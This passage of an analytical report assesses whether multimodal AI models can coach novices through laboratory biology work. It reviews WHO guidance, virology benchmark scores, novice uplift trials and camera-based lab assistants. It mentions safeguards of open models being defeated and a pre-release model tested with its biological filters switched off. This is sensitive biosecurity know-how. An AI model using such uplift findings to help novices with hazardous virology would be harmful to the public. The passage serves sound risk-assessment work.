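The WHO addresses misuse most directly when it discusses open-source models, which their developers let others download and modify. It describes these models as vulnerable to misuse, but the sources it cites there are about software security and competition between companies. It adds that researchers had defeated the safeguards of open models with methods that could also work on closed ones, and quotes a remark that anyone could run a leaked Meta model on a laptop.

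Even so, the WHO generally favours openness. Open models let smaller institutions build tools at lower cost and let outsiders inspect the code and data. The WHO recommends that governments require wide access to models built with public money, and that they support open research in public facilities under controlled conditions.

The balance may be different for biosecurity, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can block a category of requests or withdraw the model, but can't do either to a copy on someone else's laptop. How much this matters depends on whether open models coach well enough to help, which the WHO had no reason to investigate.

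### From patients to laboratory novices

Two passages come close to addressing visual coaching. In the education section, the WHO expects that developers may eventually offer interfaces that laypeople can use easily, "such as natural language or vision". In the section on patients, it warns that a person without medical expertise has no basis for challenging a model's response.

The WHO doesn't extend its points about health care to the laboratory, but one could infer a risk from them. If laypeople can show a model what they are doing, and tend to accept what it tells them, then a novice might use it to get through laboratory work that would otherwise require a teacher.

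The first passage gives the inference little support. It comes from a discussion of how much retraining health workers will need, and suggests that easier interfaces might reduce that burden. It doesn't address whether a model can detect a mistake in a video, or whether its advice would arrive in time.

The second passage is more informative, but it partly suggests a lower risk of misuse. Someone who can't recognise a wrong answer will follow good and bad advice alike. That is a safety problem for patients, but it also reduces the uplift a novice gets at the bench, as the calculation with spoiled steps showed. The randomized trial of 153 novices offers some evidence that novices struggle to judge a model's answers.

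Another difference is that a novice in the laboratory often has some means of checking the model's advice that a patient lacks. The WHO notes that for some diagnoses, no test may exist to confirm the model's conclusion. A student diluting food colouring can see that a tube is too dark, although many laboratory results are slower and harder to interpret.

The WHO notes that patients already manage physical tasks such as caring for wounds and giving injections, and that AI tools may extend this kind of self-care. This is the closest the guidance comes to discussing laypeople doing skilled manual work with a model's help, and it offers no evidence on how well they do. The WHO also cautions that although several models have passed the American medical licensing examination, passing a written test is not the same as providing safe and effective care. The same caution applies to written tests of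 laboratory knowledge.

### Where the WHO addresses misuse of biology

The WHO addresses deliberate misuse in other documents, mainly its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which covers dual-use research and biological risks. Cozier (2022), in *WHO Framework sets out to mitigate risks and unlock benefits*, reported that the framework's concerns include accidents during experiments and both inadvertent and deliberate misuse. The framework gives governments, research institutions, funders and publishers practical tools, such as checklists for assessing risk and advice on setting up boards to review dual-use research.

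BioVoice News' *WHO launches guide to safely unlock benefits of the life sciences* reported that the life sciences increasingly overlapped with other fields, including chemistry, AI and nanotechnology, and that this was changing the risks. The WHO framework came out in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT and the public chatbots that prompted the current worry about novices.

The WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* has a section on AI in its chapter on emerging technologies and potential threats, next to sections on genetic engineering and synthetic biology. The EU Global Threats programme's *WHO Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) gives the publication date as 4 July 2024, less than six months after the guidance on multimodal models. Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments* lists AI among the things the WHO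 thought could threaten a country. So by mid-2024 the WHO regarded AI as a biosecurity concern, even though its guidance on multimodal models had not mentioned one.

The laboratory guidance, however, is advice for national authorities and biomedical laboratories, according to MLO's *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024). These institutions can control who enters a laboratory and who handles dangerous material, but they have much less influence over what someone elsewhere learns from a general-purpose model.

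The WHO promised to update its guidance on multimodal models as the technology developed. It apparently had not replaced the document by May 2026, when its web page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* still listed the 2024 guidance. The models the experts discussed, such as GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2, are now several generations old. The experts' advice on audits and responsibility may remain useful, but their descriptions of what models can do are a poor guide to current systems.

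The WHO's later work on dual-use research has not filled this gap. An undated page, WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use*, describes the convergence of AI and the life sciences as an opportunity for health, then warns about dual-use research in general. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (February 2026), a supplement to the 2022 framework, doesn't mention AI. It asks private companies to follow ethical guidelines and work closely with regulators, but it addresses companies "operating in the life sciences domain", which would not obviously include the developer of a general-purpose model.

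## Tests on a screen: questions with images, and novices answering with a model's help

Much of the evidence on what models know about laboratory work comes from written tests, despite the WHO's caution about them. In virology, the best such evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Jasper Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025 for SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. About two-thirds of the questions include an image, so the test is closer than a text-only benchmark to the troubleshooting a visual coach would do.

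### How experts wrote and checked the questions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each virologist had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio also tried the questions on non-experts with web search and dropped the ones they could answer. That left 221 questions with an image and 101 with text alone.

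The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and some closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. It points out that the test doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, because virologists use all of these methods every day for beneficial research.

SecureBio wanted to test knowledge that is hard to find, so it used the web-search filter to keep the problems on which the internet helps least. A model's advantage over the internet will therefore probably look larger on these questions than on a random sample of laboratory problems.

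### All-or-nothing scoring

Each question describes a situation and offers between four and ten statements about it. To get credit, a person or model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one:

accuracy = questions with exactly the right selection / all questions

Suppose a question describes a row of food-colouring dilutions in which the fourth tube is darker than the third, then lists five statements, two of them correct. Someone who selects those two and one other scores zero, the same as someone who selects only wrong statements. This makes lucky guesses rare, because four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024.

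The rule also makes differences between respondents look larger. Suppose every question has seven statements and a respondent judges each one independently. Someone who is right about 81 percent of statements would get 23 percent of questions right, and someone who is right about 89 percent would get 44 percent. Real statements within a question are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it's a reason not to read a doubled score as double the knowledge.

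For the human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their stated specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except colleagues and language models.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

| Respondent | Score on the original test | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, within their specialties | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
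| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

The experts, who scored 22.1 percent, answered only questions in their own fields, while o3, which scored 43.8 percent, answered all 322. Most accounts of the test put these two scores side by side, but the last column is fairer because it compares the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered.

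Experts scored low partly because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus. Models are good at it, SecureBio thinks, because they have learned from the writing of very many specialists. Experts may also have scored low because some of the questions are debatable. SecureBio found a few on which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and nobody ran the experiments to settle which was right. It wondered how to test models once expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard.

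The 2025 scores are now out of date. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already overtaken the median expert in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out. The summary *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* cites that delay as a reason to assess models more rigorously before they are released.

In April 2026, SecureBio had a week's access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the provider's biological content filters switched off. The version it scored refused no questions and got 52.0 percent, more than any model SecureBio had tested before. It was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. Newer models may score higher. SecureBio now posts its results on a public dashboard and says it runs every model through the same pipeline so that differences in set-up don't distort the comparison.

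SecureBio has also revised the test. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models (models that anyone can download), tested 13 such models on the 107 text-only questions. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for experts on the same questions. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52 percent. This is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's identical score, because the two models answered different questions and Beam's included none with images.

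This is relevant to the WHO's preference for open models, which no company can withdraw. By 2026, such models were well ahead of experts on written troubleshooting questions. Reflection cautions that its results don't apply to the full test with images, so they don't show whether the same models would coach well from photographs.

### What the image adds

GPT-5.5 must have answered at least 30 percent of the image questions correctly. Its score of 52.0 percent on 322 questions is about 167 correct answers. Even if it got all 101 text-only questions right, the other 66 correct answers must have come from the 221 questions with images. The true share is probably higher, because no model is likely to answer every text-only question correctly. The same calculation for o3 gives a minimum of 18 percent.

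However, a correct answer to a question with an image doesn't prove that the model needed the image. The accompanying text describes the experiment and what the person was trying to do, and the statements suggest possible explanations. A model that knows which failures are common might choose correctly without using the image. Open-weight models scored more than 50 percent on questions without images, which shows how much they can answer from written knowledge alone.

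SecureBio reports scores for the full test and for its text-only subset, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the images. The full test includes questions that the subset leaves out, so any gap in scores could come from the images or from differences in difficulty. To measure what the images add, researchers would have to give a model the same questions with and without them.

To measure how much an image helps a model, researchers need its score without the image and its score with a written description instead, as well as the headline score. The description is included because in practice people can describe what they see. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of food-colouring questions correctly with the photograph, 55 percent with an instructor's written description instead, and 35 percent with neither. The photograph then adds 25 points over having neither, but only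 5 over a good description. If the model scores 40 percent when a beginner writes the description, the photograph adds 20 points for beginners. The comparison with a beginner's description matters most for coaching, because the case for a camera is that beginners don't know what to describe.

### How well models read scientific figures

Another benchmark, LAB-Bench, tests more directly how well models read images. Released in 2024, it included multiple-choice questions about figures and tables from research papers, and models have since come close to perfect scores on some of its parts. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) replaced it with more than 1,900 harder tasks, most of which require the model to write an answer instead of picking one.

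The figure questions come in three versions. In one, the model receives the figure as an image. In another, it receives the whole paper and has to find the figure. In the third, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well. The question writers were told to make sure that the answer was in the figure and not in the paper's main text. This makes models much less able to answer from text alone, which could inflate a score on the VCT.

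Laurent and colleagues tested models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on questions about figures and tables. They were impressed by how well the models read a figure supplied on its own, and even more by how well they read tables. The models did best when given the image, worse when given the whole paper, and worst when given neither. This drop shows that finding the relevant image is a separate difficulty from reading it. It doesn't isolate how much seeing the image helps, because a model that isn't given the figure can still search for it.

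The results are encouraging about one step of coaching but provide little evidence about the others. A published figure has labels, axes and a caption, and its authors chose it because it shows something clearly. A beginner's photograph of a rack of tubes may have glare on the plastic, a hand in the way and no label. Giving a model such a photograph is perhaps more like giving it the whole paper than a single figure, since it has to work out which part matters.

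Differences between cameras may also cause problems. *MMBU* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical images, notes that earlier studies found specialised models highly sensitive to the wording of a question and to differences between scanners and institutions. Those studies were fairly small and used images from professional equipment. Phone photographs taken under kitchen or classroom lighting would presumably vary more.

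LABBench2 also tests troubleshooting, though from text. Experts altered a written protocol so that it would clearly fail, for example by changing a temperature, and the model had to identify the error from the bad result. The instructions limit the answer to one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes. A beginner using a model without that limit would have to decide which change to try first.

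Overall, models scored between 26 and 46 percent lower on LABBench2 than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the move towards open answers and more realistic tasks. The VCT may therefore be easier than diagnosing a real failure, which doesn't come with a list of statements to choose from. SecureBio says its questions also work in an open-ended form, but the scores in the table come from the multiple-choice version.

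### Novices with a model's help

Unlike the benchmarks, the study by Zhang and colleagues tested people using models. Its eight sets of problems included questions from the VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, spent two months on the six sets with short or multiple-choice answers, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, took the two sets that involved coding, each under only one of the two conditions.

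Participants with models could choose among several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. The control group had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results. Both groups had plenty of time, from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, they entered a best guess and a confidence rating.

Zhang and colleagues report a figure of 4.16 for the gain in accuracy, which appears to be an odds ratio, comparing successes per failure in novices with and without models. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, so the risk ratio is closer to 3.5. The uplift is large by either measure, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1. However, novices with models still got most of the problems wrong.

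| Task set | Time limit | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA design by programming (one task from the coding sets) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Four of the eight sets had an expert baseline, and novices with models beat it on three. They scored 27.7 percent on the VCT, against 22.2 percent for experts, and 41.3 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against 31.0 percent. Experts did better on the fourth set, a test of general molecular biology, scoring 32.5 percent against 25.3 percent for novices with models. Novices had up to an hour and a half per question and experts had at most half an hour, so the extra time may explain part of the novices' advantage.

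#### Whether the tasks included images

Some of the source benchmarks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, contain images. Participants answered 60 VCT questions. About 41 of these would have had an image if Zhang and colleagues had picked them at random, but the actual number isn't clear. The study reports results by task set, not by whether a question had an image.

SecureBio, which created them, says at least three of the eight sets were text-only. One of these is the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which novices with models scored four times as high as those without. So most of the uplift could well come from words, and the study can't be used to estimate what a camera would add.

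#### When everyone has the right document

Novices did no better with models than without them on Long-Form Virology, a design problem with several steps. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants then had to interpret the paper but didn't have to find it, which left less for a model to help with.

If that explanation is right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding information. A beginner at a bench with a good protocol is in a similar position to these participants, and would need help with something other than finding information. The evidence is thin, though, because only 15 people attempted the task and the instructions accidentally left out a required part.

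#### How novices used the answers

Other results suggest that correction helped more than novices realised. Only 12 percent of participants with models rated finding errors as the most useful kind of help, while 35 percent chose explanations of concepts. Yet when Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify participants' written comments, they estimated that access to models made the correction of a major error 37 percentage points more common. This would support the idea that coaching works mainly through error detection, but it is safer to treat the finding as a hypothesis. The interval around the estimate runs from 6 to 67 points, and the same classification recorded model refusals for 22 percent of participants in the control condition, who had no models.

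Novices also had trouble knowing when they were right. Those who used models and said they were 100 percent confident were correct only about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for equally confident people in the control group, so the models improved judgement somewhat. Still, a laboratory worker who is certain but wrong more than half the time will waste a lot of material. Most participants (83 percent) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

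Novices with models sometimes scored far below the models alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while novices with models scored 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench the figures were 60.5 and 42.2 percent. These novices could copy the expert's written question to the model word for word, but at a bench they would have to write the question themselves.

Novices with models beat the best standalone model on one question set, Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8 to 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. The novices' score may also be higher because a few participants found questions from this set online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

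#### Limits of the sample

Ten people produced all of the results on the six question sets, so one unusually able or careless participant could shift them. Some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and may have got more out of the models than a typical beginner would. Participants also knew whether they had access to a model, which could have affected their effort. The models date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best, so the results may understate how much current models would help.

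Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The figure comes from what participants wrote afterwards, so it shows that few complained but doesn't measure how often the models withheld something useful.

### What an expert's question already contains

The virologist who wrote a VCT question has already done much of the troubleshooting by noticing that something was wrong, selecting the relevant facts and choosing a picture that shows the problem. A beginner with a dark fourth tube might instead photograph the whole rack from above, mention the brand of food colouring and forget to say that the pipette had been dripping.

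SecureBio partly accepts the objection that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. But it replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers the problems people are then most likely to fail on without an experienced adviser. It also says that a first-year student can now describe a failed experiment, show an image and get guidance comparable to a senior colleague's. The test supports this claim only if the student's description and image are about as good as an expert's, which nobody checked.

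Even a model that always gives the right answer can leave most of a beginner's problems unsolved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner notices 70 percent of problems, conveys 60 percent of those to the model and carries out good advice correctly 70 percent of the time. With perfect answers, the beginner would fix 29 percent of all problems (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29). If the model were right only half the time, that share would fall by half, to about 15 percent.

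These percentages could be different in a longer conversation. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher calls the VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only single-turn conversations, in which the model answers once. With more turns, the model could ask for a photograph from the side or ask whether the pipette had dripped. A model that watches continuously might even point out a problem the beginner hasn't noticed. The VCT doesn't measure any of this, so it could understate what a coach can do as well as overstate it. Still pictures also can't test whether a model catches a slip as it happens, an ability that newer benchmarks are meant to measure with video.

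A small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that novices can fall far short of a model's test scores, even on a written task. Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for a hazardous virology project, using only the model assigned to them. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Both models had scored at least 50 percent on the text-only VCT questions, more than double the experts' score. Yet nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's points.

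Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group with the internet alone. Twenty people are also too few to rule out that a model helps one novice in ten, the kind of effect that would worry a biosecurity specialist most. The trial does show that a model can score high on expert-written questions while novices using it fail almost completely on a longer task. Refusals, the strict scoring and the short time may have contributed to the novices' failure.

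Practising virologists were not yet using this help themselves when the VCT came out. SecureBio asked some of the experts who had worked on the test, and all of them said they did not currently use language models in their work. Almost all expected a model with such scores to make them much more productive, but this was a prediction and was not based on experience at the bench.

None of these studies involved laboratory work. A model scores a point on a benchmark if it correctly tells a student to release the plunger more slowly, but the student still has to find the right speed, keep to it for the rest of the rack and recognise whether the next tube came out better. For this reason, the trial of 153 novices scored people on their laboratory work instead of their answers.

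## Laboratory assistants that watch through a camera

Several research groups have built assistants that film people at work in ordinary laboratories and compare the footage with a written procedure. These systems resemble visual coaching more closely than written tests do, because the model has to find problems in raw video instead of reading an expert's description of them. Their developers mainly want to train staff and make experiments easier to repeat.

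### Why laboratory video is hard for models

A dilution series of food colouring is easy to follow on camera because the dye shows roughly what each tube contains. Tubes of plain water and salt water would look identical. A model could tell them apart only by following each tube from the moment someone filled it, and it might lose track if a hand hid the rack for a few seconds.

To study problems like this, Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *ProBio*, assembled 180.6 hours of video of 13 common molecular biology experiments. Eight cameras hung above the tables and instruments, and two more, which also measured depth, stood close to the main work areas. All ten cameras ran day and night and recorded more than 700 hours in total. The researchers then removed empty frames and activities such as chatting and taking notes.

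Cui and colleagues give several reasons why this footage is harder to interpret than video of sports or cooking. Most of the containers and the liquids in them are transparent and look alike. The objects are small, and one often disappears inside another. The same movement can also mean different things in different experiments. In one pair of clips, two people make similar movements with a pipette, but one is adding a buffer solution and the other is adding water. A model needs the protocol to tell them apart.

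Published protocols leave out many instructions, so Cui and colleagues asked experienced researchers to write them out. An AI coach that works from an incomplete protocol may flag a correct habit as an error because the protocol doesn't mention it, or give no warning when a beginner skips it.

Detailed labelling also takes a lot of work. The team labelled individual actions and objects in only about 11 of the 180.6 hours, and biologists checked each batch two or three times. This helps explain why models have had much less footage of laboratories to learn from than of kitchens or sports.

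People recognised the actions much better than 2023 models did. Today's models are far more capable, but two clear liquids still look the same on camera, so a better model can only get better at tracking where each one went.

Researchers next tried models on video filmed from the worker's point of view. In *Activity recognition in scientific experimentation using multimodal visual encoding* (2024), Gabrieli, Espejo Morales and colleagues at IBM Research compared several types of model on such video of chemistry experiments. They noted that nobody had yet explored how well large multimodal models could describe scientific actions in real time. Within a year, other groups were asking models to find mistakes as well.

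### Checking a recording against a protocol

One of these groups worked in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Its paper, *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025), describes an assistant that links video and speech to written procedures. The group released a preprint in October 2025 and the journal version in December. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and Nawalgaria works for Google.

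A researcher types a request in a chat window, and the software passes it to one of several specialised agents. One agent turns a narrated video of someone's work into a written protocol. Another compares a video of a later attempt with a protocol and lists apparent mistakes. Other agents search the laboratory's documents and check whether its instruments are ready.

To test the error-finding agent, a scientist recorded 28 experiments with 421 steps in total and deliberately made 70 mistakes. The agent found 74 percent of the mistakes (its recall). Only 41 percent of the mistakes it reported were real (its precision). Its overall accuracy was 77 percent. If each mistake affected one step, these rates imply roughly the following counts:

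| | Agent reported a mistake | Agent reported nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a mistake | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| Correct steps | 75 | 276 | 351 |

The accuracy figure makes the agent look better than it was. A useless program that never reported a mistake would still be 83 percent accurate, because it would be right about all 351 correct steps.

Skowronek and colleagues argue that flagging a possible error for review is better than missing a critical one. That is reasonable for a scientist who can rewatch the clip and dismiss a false alarm, but a novice often could not tell which warnings to ignore.

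False alarms would also make up a larger share of the warnings in normal use, because mistakes would be rarer than in the test, where the scientist made one at one step in six. If a student made a mistake at one step in 20 and the agent performed as it did in the test, the student would get about 24 warnings over 100 steps, and only about four would be right.

The agent wrongly flagged about 21 percent of correct steps. A false alarm does no harm if the student just checks the step and carries on. By the earlier break-even formula, false alarms can spoil up to 3.9 percent of this student's correct steps before the agent does net harm, assuming that every correct warning leads to a repair. A live version of the agent would pass that limit if more than about 18 percent of its false alarms led the student to spoil a step.

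The agent's success also depended on the type of mistake. It found 91 percent of omitted steps, but only 53 percent of errors in how the scientist carried out a step and 38 percent of changes in the order of steps. The software sampled one frame per second, and Skowronek and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to actions too fast for that rate. If the agent detects no sign of a step, it may report the step as skipped, which would produce both a high score on omitted steps and many false alarms.

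This pattern suggests limited uplift, because a printed checklist can already help a beginner avoid skipping steps. A human instructor adds most by noticing when the beginner does a step badly, and the agent missed almost half of those errors. It also had trouble identifying fine positions, such as which well of a plate someone was using, and telling apart specialised equipment that looked similar. It occasionally reported events that had not happened.

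The agent took just over two minutes on average to write its report, at a cost of less than a dollar. It worked from finished recordings, so it could help with the next attempt but couldn't prevent mistakes in the one recorded.

Skowronek and colleagues tested the system only in the laboratory where they had developed it, which probably improved its results. The person on camera was also a scientist making mistakes on purpose. A beginner may make less distinct mistakes and film the work less clearly. But the results improved during development when the team switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may well do better still.

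### Live guidance through smart glasses

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Stanford and Princeton that gives feedback while the user works. The user wears glasses that display a protocol one step at a time and stream video of the user's hands to a server. Every five to ten seconds, the server sends a short clip to a model, which compares it with the protocol. If the model detects a mistake, the glasses show or speak a correction, and the model then checks what the user does next.

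The system processes four frames per second, so a slip lasting 0.3 seconds would appear in at least one frame. Delay is a bigger problem, because if a mistake happens at the start of a ten-second clip, the wearer gets no warning until the clip has ended and the model has analysed it. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a warning that flashes when the wearer reaches for the wrong tube, early enough to prevent the mistake. With clips of five to ten seconds, the warning would often come too late to do that, unless the developers have since made the system faster.

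#### How well the models found mistakes

Cong and colleagues first tested general-purpose models on recordings of real laboratory work. Seven researchers wore cameras or smart glasses for more than 200 sessions, most lasting two to ten minutes. Five experts marked the steps and any errors, such as a lapse in sterile technique or a wrong waiting time. Each model then had to write a protocol from a video or identify the errors in it, and experts scored the answers from 0 to 5.

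Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at writing protocols, with 2.86. Leading models such as Gemini and GPT-4o scored only about 2 at finding errors. The test of the proteomics assistant also suggested that models in 2025 could follow the outline of a procedure better than they could judge how well someone carried it out.

The researchers then trained their own versions of Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, on two public collections of laboratory video and part of their own recordings. They report that the largest version detected errors with more than 90 percent accuracy on videos held back from training, and that it outperformed GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The accuracy figure is a percentage of correct judgements, so it can't be compared directly with the scores out of 5.

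The result suggests that specialised training can remove much of the weakness in general models. The improvement may not carry over fully to other laboratories, because the held-back videos came from the same collections as the training videos. Even 90 percent accuracy could produce a lot of bad advice. If a model were right about 90 percent of faulty steps and 90 percent of correct ones, a student who makes a mistake at one step in 20 would get about two false warnings for every true one.

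#### Who used and tested the systems

Far fewer people have used LabOS live than appear in its recordings. Cong and colleagues report that two researchers wore the glasses during stem-cell projects. In one project, LabOS guided the wearer through the protocol and could flag departures from it. In the other, it recorded an experienced researcher's work so that a beginner could learn from the recording later. These trials show that the equipment works in a real laboratory, but two trained users are too few to estimate how often it helps.

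Cong and colleagues include six employees of NVIDIA, the chip company whose vision-language models LabOS uses, according to Scientific American. Stanford University lists the technology's development stage as "Lab Prototype".

Other groups have built similar systems. *Agentic Lab* combines language and vision models with an augmented-reality display, for work on cells and organoids (small tissue models grown from cells). *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) presents APEX, which works through mixed-reality goggles. Two of APEX's developers carried out all of its experiments, and one of them also helped run the benchmarks. The senior researcher, Jia Liu, discloses that he cofounded the company AIScientists.

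Developers usually test an early prototype themselves, which is reasonable because they can repair it when it fails. But they also know which camera angles work and how to phrase a request, so their results are closer to the best the system can do than to what a new user would get.

### Video benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks make it easier to compare models, though most cover only one part of coaching. *ExpStar* (2025) covers commentary, in which a model describes what is happening in a video of an experiment. *SciVideoBench* (2025) contains questions about videos of real experiments, and answering them requires measurement, calculation or an understanding of the concepts. A model could do well on both and still miss a beginner's mistake.

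*EgoErrorVQA* (2026) tests error detection directly, using first-person video of 31 types of activity. Its questions are worded the way a user might ask an assistant. But the activities come from everyday life, where objects tend to be larger and easier to tell apart than tubes of clear liquid.

#### Demonstrations made to order

*LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well video generators can demonstrate a laboratory technique. The model receives a photograph of a bench and a written instruction, then produces a clip of someone carrying out the task there. If the clips were reliable, a beginner could see each step performed with the equipment in front of them, which an ordinary instructional video can't show.

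The benchmark has 204 tasks from five scientific disciplines. About half involve a single step, and the rest are short sequences in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Fu and colleagues tested eight generators and scored each clip against a checklist that experts had reviewed:

overall score = core quality × completion × scene × safety

Core quality combines the scores for objects, actions, results and physical plausibility. Completion is 1 if the clip meets every critical requirement, 0.5 if it misses one and 0 if it misses two or more. The scene factor is 0 if the clip clearly breaks the continuity of the workspace, and the safety factor is 0 if it shows unsafe work. Otherwise, each is 1. A clip with a core quality of 80 that misses one critical requirement therefore scores 40 at most.

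Fu and colleagues had people score the clips and also had GPT-5.6 Sol score them from four frames per second:

| Generator | Score from people | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 44.3 | 46.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 43.0 | 45.1 |
| Wan 3.0 | 37.3 | 44.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 15.4 | 25.9 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 11.5 | 22.8 |
| LingBot Video | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 5.8 | 19.4 |
| LTX 2.3 | 3.0 | 22.1 |

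The best generator, MiniMax H3, scored only 44.3 out of 100 with human raters. On the short sequences, it scored 94.6 for keeping objects consistent but 63.8 for performing the right actions. Its clips could look convincing but leave out a step or use the wrong object, and a beginner would have trouble noticing. Fu and colleagues conclude that current generators are unreliable as the only source of laboratory instruction.

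Fu and colleagues took many of their reference videos from YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site, so a novice can already watch real people doing much of this work correctly.

The last column of the table also gives some indirect evidence of how well a 2026 model detects errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had a checklist for every clip, which is more help than a coach would normally have, yet its average scores were higher than people's for all eight generators, and much higher for the weaker ones. This suggests that it passed many clips in which people saw a critical failure.

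The comparison is a limited test of coaching because generated clips contain oddities that real footage does not, such as objects that melt or merge, and a model may handle a real mistake differently. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the generators in nearly the same order as people did, so its judgements were far from random. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problems that Skowronek and Cong found in 2025.

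### Benefits for training and reproducibility

The case for these assistants starts with how hard it is to repeat other people's experiments. Scientific American cites a 2016 survey in which more than 70 percent of researchers said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's work. Cui and colleagues blame such failures mainly on unclear protocols. Scientific American also mentions poor statistics, pressure to publish and small mistakes at the bench. A camera could help with unclear protocols and bench mistakes, but not with poor statistics or pressure to publish.

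The evidence is strongest for documentation. Skowronek and colleagues had their assistant write protocols for ten procedures, from simple pipetting to operating a mass spectrometer, using videos in which researchers explained what they were doing. Human raters compared the assistant's protocols with the laboratory's established ones and gave the assistant's an average of 4.1 out of 5 for qualities such as completeness and technical accuracy. Video can record an expert's relational tacit knowledge and keep it available after the expert leaves. IBM Research has a similar aim with its *lab that learns*, a project to record laboratory work through video, audio and other data.

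A good protocol is only a step towards reproducibility. To measure the assistant's effect on reproducibility, researchers would need to have several laboratories repeat the same procedure, some with the assistant's protocol and some with an ordinary one, and compare how much results varied within each group.

The main evidence on training is a claim about LabOS. Cong and colleagues used the system to record experts performing a standard cell-engineering procedure, then had it guide junior scientists through the same work. They report that the junior scientists achieved an efficiency of more than 80 percent. According to Scientific American, these scientists had trained with LabOS for one week, and Cong said he could not tell their results from those of experts.

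Cong and colleagues measured the outcome in the cells, which is stronger evidence than a rating of how helpful the advice seemed. But they compared the junior scientists with experts, not with other junior scientists who had trained for a week in the usual way. Without that control group, the result doesn't measure uplift, because a week of practice with a good protocol and a video of an expert might have been enough. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto researcher who had no part in developing LabOS, told Scientific American that the field needs shared standards and validation.

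The claimed benefit matters for biosecurity because it depends on the same ability as the risk. If smart glasses can bring junior scientists to an expert's level in a week, they might also speed up learning for someone with harmful intentions. Anyone who accepts the training claim therefore can't dismiss the risk on the grounds that coaching doesn't work.

The people in these tests also had advantages that a novice working alone would lack. Junior scientists already have laboratory experience, and experts had given the system a reliable protocol and recordings of the work done properly. Scientific American describes LabOS as open-source, so outsiders may be able to obtain the software. They would still need a reliable protocol for the model to compare their work with, and to copy LabOS's training of junior scientists, they would also need an expert willing to be filmed.

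## Small pilots, including a test of live camera and voice guidance

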